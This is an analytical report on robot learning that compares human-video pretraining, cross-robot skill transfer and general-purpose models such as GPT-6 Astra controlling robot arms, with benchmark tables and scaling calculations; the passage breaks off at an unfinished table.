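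Figure tested whether this data helps a robot by renting 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and running Helix 2.5 on three chores, with 140 trials of each. The company had already trained the robot on these chores in other places. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it, so the test was zero-shot for places and objects but not for tasks. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position or messed up the bed.

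Figure allowed one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and gave no credit for a partly finished chore. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, which copies the counts from Figure's chart, reports the following results.

| Chore | Requirement | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
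| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making the bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without pretraining, but the counts come to 8.3%. The Wilson interval for 237 of 420 is 52% to 61%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because each home had 14 trials on average and trials in the same home are likely to have similar results.

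The scoring understates how well the robot did individual steps. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, 62% for all four towels implies about 89% for each. By the same calculation, 40% for all 14 toys implies about 94% for each. A household might be happy with a robot that leaves one toy on the floor, but probably not with one that needs a person to step in.

Figure ran the test itself and chose the homes, chores and scoring rules. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which would have made it harder to favour the pretrained model. The reporter for 极客公园 thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Figure also says it didn't build Index around the test, because none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the dataset. But at 35 minutes of data per second, 1.90% of one week's uploads is 6,700 hours, about four times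 the Toyota team's entire set of demonstrations.

Two competitors criticised the results. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's ACT-2 model had folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, although each attempt involved one garment and Figure's robot had to handle four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, called Figure's numbers evidence that imitation learning doesn't generalise at all. He expects a robot to succeed every time in a new place, which is too strict a test of whether it generalises at all. The rise from 8% to 56% with the same chore data shows that the robot learned something useful for unfamiliar homes from human recordings. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because few customers would pay for a robot that fails at 44% of its chores.

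### Predicting the benefit of more data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing used in training. Many scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the error by the same amount. Generalist AI uses this one:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, and $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next action after fine-tuning on a task. Researchers find the constants $D_c$ and $\alpha$ by fitting the formula to their experimental results.

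Suppose $D_c$ is 1,000 hours and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The error is 1 with 1,000 hours of data and $(1/32)^{0.2} = 0.5$ with 32,000 hours. Halving the error again, to 0.25, takes 32 times as much data again, for a total of 1,024,000 hours. The first halving therefore takes 31,000 extra hours and the second takes 992,000. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, each halving would take 1,024 times as much data. A company may therefore be unable to afford the data needed for a predicted improvement, even if the scaling law is reliable.

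Figure trained four models on nested portions of Index, each twice as large as the one before, and kept the model size and the later robot training the same. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with every doubling. Figure calls this a transfer scaling law because the data comes from people and the error is in predicting a robot's actions. It used the results from the three models trained on less data to predict the error of the fourth, and was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four.

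The forecast is impressively accurate, but it covers only an eightfold range of data. It also forecasts prediction error, whereas customers care about finished chores. Figure's success rates cover only two conditions, with and without Index, so they can't show how much more data it would take to raise the success rate from 56% to 90%. Prediction error is still a useful guide. Nvidia trained a model called EgoScale on more than 20,000 hours of human video and found that its prediction error correlated strongly with its performance on real robots.

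Generalist AI's experiments with GEN-0 covered more tasks. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, up to 270,000 hours, and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16 and raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. A company that buys more data may therefore also have to pay for a larger model, which will be harder to run on a robot.

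Generalist AI's GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on a small group of tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for models without pretraining. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task, and its pretraining included no robot data. But its dataset was only about twice as large as GEN-0's. Generalist AI had also improved its training methods and added reinforcement learning, so more data can explain only part of the rise from 64% to 99%.

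Generalist AI pretrained its newest model, GEN-1.5, for more than eight months and saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off. During that time the company changed the model's architecture and algorithms as well as adding data, so these results don't isolate the effect of data either.

### Where more data stopped helping

*HumanScale*, by researchers from several universities and Nvidia, compared human and robot data directly. The team pretrained the same world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of either first-person video or recordings from various robots. They then trained each version on 15 tasks with AgiBot robots and measured its prediction error on those tasks and on 25 others.

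| Pretraining, 5,000 hours | Error on the 15 trained tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Human video and robot recordings were almost equally good for the trained tasks. On new tasks, the error fell steadily from 0.0234 at 100 hours as the researchers added human video, but it stayed near 0.025 however many hours of robot recordings they added. They think this is because robot data comes from a limited set of laboratories and scripted tasks, so extra hours add little variety.

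That result limits the value of large robot datasets, though recordings from robots working in hundreds of different homes might not have the same problem. The evidence that human video beats robot recordings comes only from prediction error. The paper's abstract overstates this evidence by saying that human video raised success on real robots by up to 90 percentage points over an equal amount of robot data. The physical test compared the human-video model with one that had no such pretraining, and didn't include a model pretrained on robot data.

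*Open-HumanWAM*, from much of the same team, extended the experiment to 50,000 hours of human video and measured success instead of error. In simulated tests under unfamiliar conditions, the success rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data increased by the same factor. The success rate rose faster when the added video showed new tasks and scenes than when it showed more of the existing ones. Generalist AI had also found that quality and variety mattered more than volume.

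Progress on real robots was slower. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no further training for those tasks. This is about five percentage points for each doubling of the total hours. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but if each doubling kept adding five points, reaching 90% would take almost 12 more doublings, or about 190 million hours. At its present rate, Figure would need ten years to collect that much. GEN-1's results suggest that better methods or a little training on each task would shorten this time considerably.

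*EgoStudy* (2026) found that larger amounts of human video improved predictions of wrist movement more than predictions of finger movement. This fits Brooks's argument about dexterity, since a camera can follow a wrist but often loses sight of fingertips behind an object such as a cup. Sensor gloves might narrow the gap between wrist and finger predictions.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the Physical Intelligence study described earlier, contains another result that favours companies that own robot data. After sufficiently varied robot pretraining, adding human video nearly doubled the model's performance in situations that appeared only in the video. But GEN-1 and Helix 2.5 learned from people without any robot pretraining, so not every design needs it.

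### Who benefits from owning the data

A company that doesn't want to build its own version of Index can buy human recordings. Humyn Labs, founded in early 2026, offers up to 200,000 hours of household work filmed with head-mounted cameras. Dotson (2026) reports in *Humyn Labs raises $47M to bridge the gap* that the company raised $47 million in November ($26 million in equity and $21 million in debt) to expand in Brazil, South Korea and India. Figure takes in 200,000 hours in about four days, so suppliers like Humyn will find it hard to compete on volume. They can offer countries, workplaces or measurements that an app doesn't cover.

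Generalist AI buys recordings from several suppliers and trains test models on each batch to see which helps most. In one comparison of eight batches, the model trained on the worst batch had an error about 5% higher than the model trained on the best, on tasks requiring dexterity. A buyer that can measure such differences can drop a poor supplier before spending much.

For work in unfamiliar places, human data now has better experimental support than robot data, but the companies buying it may not gain a lasting advantage. Ma, Li and colleagues have published their 50,000 hours, and another free dataset contains 100,000 hours from factory workers. Figure has far more, but each further doubling costs twice as much as the last, and a competitor with a smaller, more varied collection might get most of the benefit.

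Companies with robots in the field have a different advantage, because they can record how their own robots fail, which videos of people can't show. Weave's laundry robots missed far fewer grasps after Physical Intelligence trained on such records. A fleet of 2,100 robots running day and night, or 6,300 working eight hours a day, would also match Index in hours. But most robots now at work do one narrow job, and GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task. The evidence therefore doesn't favour either group as a whole. A company probably needs varied human data to prepare its model and much less robot data to make it reliable, and the human data is easier to buy.

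One company could settle much of this by training three versions of the same model, one on human recordings, one on records from working robots, and one on a mixture, spending the same amount on each. Each version would get the same small set of task data. Outsiders would then test all three in homes and workplaces that were not in the training data, counting finished jobs and interventions per hour. They would need several hundred trials of each version to detect a ten-point difference, and the company would have to repeat the experiment at several budgets to see whether the improvement continued.

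If the model trained on data from people kept improving while the one trained on data from working robots levelled off, a large robot fleet would be of little use as a source of pretraining data. Tesla's plan to keep thousands of robots practising would look much better than it does now if training on robot data led to far fewer interventions for the same money.

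## Whether skills carry over from one robot to another

Data from working robots is worth much more if it also improves robots with different bodies. If Weave's laundry recordings help a humanoid fold towels, for example, Physical Intelligence could serve the humanoid's maker with data it already has, and each new customer would improve the model for the others. But if the recordings help only robots like Weave's, a supplier has to collect new data for each type of robot, and a company such as Figure, with hundreds of identical robots, has the advantage.

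Transfer doesn't have to be perfect for the independent model makers to benefit. Take a supplier whose customers use 20 kinds of robot and have recorded 1,000 hours on each, and an integrated startup with 5,000 hours from its own robot. Let $k$ be the value of an hour from a different robot, as a fraction of an hour from the right one. For any one customer, the supplier's data is then worth

$$1{,}000 + 19{,}000\,k \text{ hours,}$$

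which passes 5,000 when $k$ reaches about 21%. These figures are invented, and the real value of $k$ surely depends on the task and on how alike the robots are. It can also be negative, if data from other robots makes the model worse.

### What differs between two bodies

A command that suits one robot can be wrong for another. If a shoulder joint turns 5 degrees, the end of a straight 40-centimetre arm moves 3.5 centimetres, and the end of an 80-centimetre arm moves 7 centimetres. Two robots' cameras may also view the same cup from different angles. A parallel gripper, which has two flat fingers that open and close, needs one number to describe its position, while a five-fingered hand needs many.

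Robots also differ in timing. The UR5e, an industrial arm that Physical Intelligence uses, accepts 20 commands a second, and the company's other robots accept 50. A chunk of 50 movements therefore lasts 2.5 seconds on the UR5e and one second on the others.

### Making one model fit many bodies

The simplest shared format is a list of numbers long enough for the most complicated robot. π0 used 18 numbers for each movement and filled the unused places with zeros for robots that needed fewer. The network had to learn what each number meant on each robot.

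Commands for the hand's position, like those Dream-1 gives, remove part of this problem. "Move the gripper five centimetres to the left" means the same on any arm. But two arms given the same command may not move equally far, because their motors and controllers differ. *SPACE* (2026) therefore describes each action by how far the hand actually moved. This also allows training on recordings from handheld grippers, which have no motors to command. In one test, the researchers trained a cloth-handling policy only on data from a UR5, a single arm with six joints, then ran it on a Franka FR3, a single arm with seven.

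Hand commands may matter less when a model has already trained on the robot. Physical Intelligence compared them with joint commands in its earlier models and found no clear difference in transfer. Those models had trained on other tasks with the test robots, so they could learn how the joints moved. Dream-1 can't learn this for a robot it has never controlled, which is probably why Dream Labs relies on hand positions.

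Another approach is to train a policy on many robot bodies. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, describes two early examples from 2018, a policy that received a list of the robot's dimensions and physical properties and a network whose structure copied the robot's limbs. More recent work relies on the variety of bodies used in training. In 2025, Ai and colleagues trained walking policies on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, and the policies generalised better as the number of bodies grew. The policies also worked on two real robots absent from training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1.

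For robot arms, the turning point was Open X-Embodiment (2023), in which 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 robots. The researchers trained versions of two existing Google models on part of this collection. In laboratories with little data, the smaller model succeeded about 1.5 times as often as the methods those laboratories had been using. It didn't help laboratories that already had a large dataset, apparently because it was too small to learn from such varied data. The larger model did help there. On Google's robot, it also succeeded about three times as often as the version without the pooled data at skills that appeared only in another arm's recordings. Most of the robots were single arms with simple grippers, so the project provides little evidence about hands with fingers.

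Robots can also share skills through models that predict video. A cup moving to a shelf looks much the same whichever robot carries it, so a model can learn what should happen from one body and learn separately how another body makes it happen. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the paper that introduced DreamZero, reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video from other robots or people, with no record of motor commands, improved performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42% in relative terms (a rise from 40% to 57%, for example).

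### Folding shirts with industrial arms

In the best-documented transfer of a delicate skill, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded laundry on a pair of UR5e arms. The company had recorded most of its laundry folding on a small, light two-armed robot, and none on the UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. But both robots have two arms with parallel grippers, and π0.7 had already trained on other tasks with the UR5e arms.

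π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold a T-shirt that began flat on the table. For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators to do the same by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, and they got no practice before their first attempt.

| | Success rate | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
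| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten operators, three attempts each | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Thirty pass-or-fail attempts can't produce exactly 80.6%, so the company must have counted or averaged differently. If the operators succeeded 24 times, the Wilson interval for their success rate is 63% to 90%, so the model could be noticeably better or worse than the operators. The UR5e is also awkward to control remotely, and the operators would probably have improved with practice. The result is still impressive as a test of transfer, because neither the operators nor the model had folded a shirt on this robot before.

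π0.7 did more than replay the movements in its training data. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the model gripped from straight above, which suits the longer arms. It had help from a separate image model, which drew what the robot's cameras should see a little later. π0.7 then chose movements that would lead to that picture. Folding improved significantly with these pictures, but a new set took 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre processors, so the method would add to a customer's computing bill.

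Physical Intelligence also tested easier tasks, and the size of the change in body made a clear difference.

| Task | Robot that supplied the task data | Robot tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small, two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack; organising food containers | UR5e, two arms | Small, two arms | π0.5 did very poorly; the newer models did well |
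| Putting a shirt in a bag | Small, two arms | UR5e, one arm | π0.7 did much better than the earlier models |

π0.7's success rates are between 60% and 80% on tasks new to the model or to the robot performing them, and often exceed 90% on familiar tasks. A customer would therefore still need to fine-tune the model for most paid jobs, but could start with a robot that usually succeeds. The customer could also record the first demonstrations on a cheap robot that is easy to control, then transfer the skill to an expensive industrial arm.

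### From grippers to five fingers

Google DeepMind has tried transferring skills between robots with larger physical differences. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model trained on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot with parallel grippers. DeepMind fine-tuned the model on a small amount of data from each of two other robots. One was a pair of Franka arms, which also had parallel grippers and was fairly similar to ALOHA 2. The other was Apptronik's Apollo, a full-size humanoid with five-fingered hands.

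The Franka version averaged 63% on tasks from its fine-tuning data, which was only level with, or slightly better than, a good policy trained for each task alone. Its advantage became substantial when the testers changed the scene's appearance, the starting positions or the shapes of the objects. The model had apparently learned to cope with unfamiliar conditions from ALOHA 2's data, and it kept this ability on the new robot. For a customer whose products and lighting change often, that could matter more than a few extra points in a fixed test.

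*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tests whether a robot can do tasks recorded only on another robot, which DeepMind calls motion transfer. The company trained one model on data from all three robots, then tested each robot on such tasks. ALOHA, for example, had to perform ten tasks from the Franka arms, such as hanging tools on an upright panel. ALOHA's own recordings were mostly of table-top work with little vertical movement. The test is well designed because a model trained on those recordings alone can't do the ten tasks, so the skill has to come from the other robot.

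DeepMind went further in September 2025, announcing that tasks recorded only on ALOHA also worked on the Franka arms and Apollo, and vice versa. Moving from ALOHA to Apollo is a much bigger change than in π0.7's shirt test. However, the training data already included Apollo, and a five-fingered hand can do many gripper tasks by pinching. A harder test would be to transfer between two different humanoids a task that needs several fingers to move separately, such as turning a screwdriver within the hand.

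### Robots that Dream-1 had never controlled

π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 had both trained on the robots in their transfer tests. Dream-1's robots were new to the model, and often the task and the place were new too.

Its predecessor, DreamZero, needed 30 minutes of recordings from a new robot, the two-armed YAM, in which an operator moved objects around without a set list of tasks. DreamZero could then attempt jobs on the YAM that were not in the recordings. Dream Labs says such generalisation used to take hundreds or thousands of hours of data from the new robot.

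The company has since shown Dream-1 controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and a range of real ones. The real robots include the PR2, an 18-year-old research machine, and Baxter, which Rodney Brooks's former company made. They differ in size, age and arm length, but all have two arms and parallel grippers. Dream Labs selected the simulated attempts it published, so they show that the model can work on these robots but not how often it does. The company calls the results "early signs".

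吕 gives a more useful figure from an evaluation that Dream Labs published: an average score of 59% per task, well below the 80% reported for simple pick-and-place jobs. Robocurve probably ran this evaluation, since Dream Labs names it among the sites that tried Dream-1 before its release. The startup investor Y Combinator says Robocurve scores robot models on reproducible real-world tests, partly because laboratories otherwise evaluate their own models. An outside score is better evidence than selected videos, although 吕 cautions that it doesn't predict success in a factory or home.

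### When data from other robots does harm

Pooling data from different robots can make a robot perform worse, as *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) shows for walking robots. The researchers compared one model trained on recordings from many robots with models trained separately for each. When much of the data came from poor attempts, the shared model did worse on average. Four of the quadrupeds, including Unitree's Go1 and Go2, did much better with it, but Unitree's two-legged H1 and G1, which had few similar robots in the dataset, did much worse.

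The losses disappeared when the researchers used mostly expert recordings, and also when each robot learned only from its own poor attempts. Neither poor data nor a mix of robot bodies was therefore enough to cause the losses on its own. This matters for companies that plan to train on everything their customers' robots do, including the failures. Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes so that π0.7 can learn from poor attempts without copying them. In a laundry-folding test, the model kept improving as the company added lower-quality data with these labels. Without the labels, adding such data could make the model worse.

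The H1 did well in the experiment with 1,000 generated bodies and badly in this one. The two studies used different training methods, but the most likely explanation is that many of the generated bodies resembled the H1, while few robots in the later dataset did. If so, the number of a supplier's robots that resemble the customer's matters more than the total. A humanoid maker would gain little from joining a pool made up almost entirely of arms with parallel grippers.

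Even where pooling data from different robots helps, the reason is often unclear. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that a policy might be learning movements from other robots, learning only general behaviour, or just getting used to more varied images. The paper studies recordings of different robots doing similar tasks in similar surroundings, which could teach a model how one body corresponds to another. If these matched recordings prove much more useful than unrelated ones, a supplier would do better to pay for them than to wait for whatever its customers send.

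### A test for the two strategies

Transfer between two-armed robots with parallel grippers is now good enough to be commercially useful, which favours suppliers in that part of the market. There is much less evidence of transfer for hands with fingers, where Figure and Genesis AI compete. Most demanding work also still requires recordings from the customer's own robot. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, which don't belong to any particular robot. It then added data from several robots, including more than 7,200 hours it collected in real homes.

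Integrated startups would also benefit from better transfer. Figure will want skills from Figure 03 to work on Figure 4, and it could train on bought or free recordings from other robots. But strong transfer would make its fleet's data less of an advantage, because a rival could reach similar performance without owning the same robot.

To compare the strategies, an outside tester could choose a humanoid with five-fingered hands and keep its data out of a supplier's training set. The supplier would adapt its model with 1, 10 and 100 hours of recordings from that humanoid, while the robot's maker would train a model on thousands of hours from the same machine. Both models would attempt the same jobs in unfamiliar places over several hundred trials, and some jobs would require moving the fingers separately.

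If the supplier's model matched the maker's after 10 hours, few robot companies could justify the cost of training their own. If it still performed much worse after 100 hours, owning the robot would be a real advantage, at least for skilled hands. The tester should also give the supplier's model all of the maker's recordings. If it then outperformed the maker's model, the maker would have a good reason to share its data with the supplier, provided the contract kept competitors from benefiting.

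## General-purpose models tested against models trained on robots

A robot-trained model usually needs recordings from a new robot before it can do demanding work on it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, needs only a written description of how to command the robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was surprisingly good. Since then, research groups have tested Astra and its rivals on hundreds of tasks, sometimes alongside robot-trained models.

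### How a language model moves an arm

In direct control, the general-purpose model itself decides where the robot's hand should go. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist and one overhead.

1. It gives the model the task, instructions for operating the robot, the three camera images and the arms' current positions.
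2. The model writes seven numbers for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it should open.
3. Conventional software converts these numbers into joint angles and limits how far an arm can move at once.
4. The arms move, the harness sends new images, and the model chooses its next action. This continues until the model declares the task finished, gives up or has used 40 actions.

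The conversion in step 3, called inverse kinematics, is ordinary geometry. Suppose an arm has two 40-centimetre links and its hand must be 40 centimetres from its shoulder. The links and that distance form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at the elbow is 60 degrees. General-purpose models do better when they leave this calculation to software. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, found that Astra succeeded in 43% of simulated trials when it could use inverse kinematics, and in 20% when it had to work out the joint angles itself.

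The model can also write a program that finds an object, calculates a grasp and moves the arm. The program can run without the model, which can later correct and reuse it. When a program fails in Nvidia's ASPIRE, the model examines images from before and after each movement, repairs the code, runs it again and adds the lesson to a library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these steps raised ASPIRE's average success on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with deliberate changes, from 14% to 62%. Searching through variations of the programs added another 10 percentage points.

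Supervising a robot-trained model is the oldest of the three methods. In 2022 Google's SayCan had a language model choose the steps of a job while other software carried them out, because language models couldn't yet produce the movements. Today's general-purpose models can also reject or correct movements that a robot-trained model proposes.

### Results in simulation

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated table-top tasks for one arm with a two-fingered gripper. Wu and colleagues ran Astra on all of them and compared it with models trained on robots. The test was zero-shot, with no prior training on these tasks.

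| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Embo-Harness | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra with an earlier harness, SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% |
| FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model | 42.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, from Nvidia | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% |

Astra's lead is large, but the comparison favours it in a few ways. Embo-Harness can use a VLA to propose movements for Astra to refine, so the 83.3% isn't due to Astra alone. The researchers also chose the harness's settings on 20 tasks from the same benchmark. The comparison omits several of the strongest robot-trained models, including π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2.5, and π0.5 is 17 months older than Astra.

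Results depend heavily on the harness, as the 26-point gap between the two Astra entries shows. Wu and colleagues more than doubled Astra's success rate on their 20 development tasks without training the model.

| Change to the harness | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 movement steps between looks instead of 15 | 43% | 58% |
| Much more reasoning before each action | 58% | 65% |
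| Images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 65% | 83% |
| Option to send several actions at once | 83% | 90% |

Removing the wrist camera, by contrast, cut success from 65% to 30%. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a similar finding that Claude models' performance on robot tasks depended strongly on how researchers connected them to the robot. A low score may therefore be due as much to a poor harness as to the model itself.

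Sharper images help because Astra estimates distances poorly. In tests by Wu and colleagues, its estimates of where objects were had an average error of 9 centimetres with the sharpest images and 14 with the coarsest. A 9-centimetre error is enough to miss a cup, but Astra can correct its estimate using new images as the gripper approaches. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), extra perception tools raised Astra's successes from 38 to 56 out of 60 simulated cases. Better perception may therefore help Astra more than robot data would for simple grasping.

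RoboDojo is a harder simulated benchmark in which two-armed robots do tasks such as folding clothes and building towers. Leet and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on all 42 tasks, and that it beat all 40 published robot-trained entries. According to Williams, Astra held first place only briefly. It was also unreliable, succeeding in only 22% of the 2,100 RoboDojo episodes that *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed.

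Robot-trained models do better when they have been trained for the task. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot company Galbot, compares partial-credit scores on ten RoboDojo tasks. Astra scored 37.8 out of 100, and the best robot-trained entry, from Galaxea, scored 38.3. Most of the selected tasks were ones on which π0.5 had done poorly. Astra sorted objects by category perfectly but scored zero when it had to copy a sorting sequence.

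The robot-trained model scored much higher with multi-fingered hands. Galbot fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, and the fine-tuned model averaged 44.2 points, compared with 16.6 for Astra. Astra often pushed an object away as the fingers closed, or lifted it with too weak a grip.

Du and colleagues studied Astra's failures by examining actions for which it had stated an aim, such as closing the gripper around a block. They used another instance of Astra to judge whether each action had achieved its aim. Bad grasps were the most common failure across the 12 benchmarks, usually because the gripper closed slightly too high or to one side. Half of Astra's successful episodes included at least one failed action. It eventually recovered from 64% of failed grasps but only 36% of alignment errors, such as holding a plug beside its socket, and extra attempts hardly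 helped with alignment.

The study also found that Astra acted on the wrong object, or in the wrong order, in 0.2% of failed actions. This figure excludes cases where Astra chose the wrong aim, because each action was compared with Astra's own stated aim. If the task was to press key 3 and Astra announced that it would press key 7, pressing 7 counted as correct.

Newer general-purpose models are not necessarily better at controlling robots. In the simulated test *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 episodes and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. On 12 of the 48 scenes, with five trials each, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 49 of 60 episodes, GPT-6 Astra in 51 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 32. The difference between the two Astra versions is too small to show that either is better. Du and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 only to judge actions, and it was almost as accurate at this as GPT-6 Astra.

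### Results on physical robots

Leet and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models on real robot arms, giving each model 20 trials on each of six tasks. Real arms can overheat and sag under their own weight, cameras drift out of alignment, and the task can't be paused while a model computes, as it can in a simulator. The scoring gave partial credit, so a model that put one of three objects into a safe got 25%, and it needed to put in all three and close the lid to get 100%.

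Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5% at its high reasoning setting. Models rarely completed a whole task within 40 actions, but five of the nine stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials. In the hardest task, standing up bottles, the models' best configurations got one bottle upright in 6 of 180 trials and never got two upright.

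Astra graded the videos of these trials, including its own, which is a potential conflict of interest. Du and colleagues found that it graded its own actions strictly. It passed only 7% of the Astra actions that people had marked as failures, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 28%.

The models usually identified the right next step, and mostly failed because they ran out of actions. Some wasted actions on missed grasps, and a few mistakes could not be undone, such as squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach. Astra can do much better when time matters less. In trials by Jia and colleagues that took tens of minutes, it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight physical task set-ups. Leet and colleagues chose a tight limit because a robot that needs 20 minutes for a simple job has little practical use.

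Smaller tests on physical robots show which tasks suit Astra. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes trials with a Franka arm. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) used a small SO-101 arm and showed Astra five demonstrations of each task.

| Task | Successes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks and packing fruit | 10 of 10 | Wu and colleagues |
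| Stacking tape rolls | 3 of 3 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Stacking cups | 8 of 10 | Kim and colleagues |
| Arranging flowers and washing dishes | 5 of 10 | Wu and colleagues |
| Closing a lid | 2 of 10 | Kim and colleagues |
| Plugging in a plug | 0 of 5 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |

These samples are tiny, but they match the pattern Du and colleagues found in thousands of actions, that Astra does well on jobs that tolerate an error of a centimetre and badly on jobs that need more precision. Astra often gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would let the plug fit the socket. But when Kim and colleagues also showed it short demonstrations of how to correct a misaligned lid, its successes rose from 2 to 5 out of 10.

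None of these results includes a robot-trained model on the same physical robot, so they can't show which kind would do better there.

Direct control also carries risks that do not appear in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their physical tests after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements and damaging the hardware.

### What a doubling every 54 days would mean

Leet and colleagues found that the record score in their test doubled every 53.9 days among models released between July and October 2026. In a year there would be 365 / 53.9 = 6.8 doublings, and

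$$2^{365/53.9} \approx 109.$$

A score of 48.4% cannot improve a hundredfold because the scale stops at 100%. At the measured rate, a model would reach that maximum 56 days after the present record. The rise in scores must therefore slow soon, even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

A more sensible forecast would track the ratio of completed to unfinished work, which has no upper limit. At a score of 48.4%, the ratio is 0.94. If it doubled every 53.9 days, the score would be 65% after one doubling and 99% after a year. That is still optimistic, because the last few points are probably the hardest. For example, the bottle task was difficult partly because the bottles stood near the limit of the arms' reach, which better reasoning may not fix.

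The rate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 36.1 to 59.5 days, which means an increase of between 70-fold and 1,100-fold in a year. The rate also depends on the limit of 40 actions. A model that learns to grasp in three actions instead of six gets further before reaching the limit, so part of the rise reflects efficiency, which is still real progress for customers.

The title *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* refers to Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. The test shows that general-purpose models are improving quickly, but it included no robot-trained models, so it can't show how much of a gap remains between the two.

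### Time and money

Across 74 matched tasks, Du and colleagues measured a median of 31.9 seconds between an observation and Astra's next action. π0.5 took 0.11 seconds, so it was 290 times as fast. A half-minute delay only slows the task when nothing is moving, but it is far too long if the robot has to catch a slipping cup.

Walking is a more extreme case. In Galbot's simulated test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, or two hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

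Slow decisions also leave the robot idle. When Kim and colleagues had Astra play a crossword game with letter cubes for an hour, the arm moved for only 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

Faster service costs more. In Leet and colleagues' test, Astra with OpenAI's ultrafast option completed a subtask every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 38 cents per subtask, or about $5.50 an hour, but took more than four minutes for each. Dream Labs advertises continuous control with Dream-1 from $3 an hour, though Dream-1 has much less general knowledge.

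The record for subtasks per hour doubled every 45 days and the lowest cost per subtask halved every 23 days, but Leet and colleagues estimated these rates from only four and three record-setting results, respectively. If decision speed also doubled every 45 days, Astra's successors would need about a year to match π0.5. Subtasks per hour can't keep doubling for that long, because the arm also needs time to move.

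### Combining the two kinds of model

Several groups, mostly using Astra, have tried having a robot-trained model make the quick movements and a general-purpose model check them.

| Test | Astra alone | Robot-trained model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
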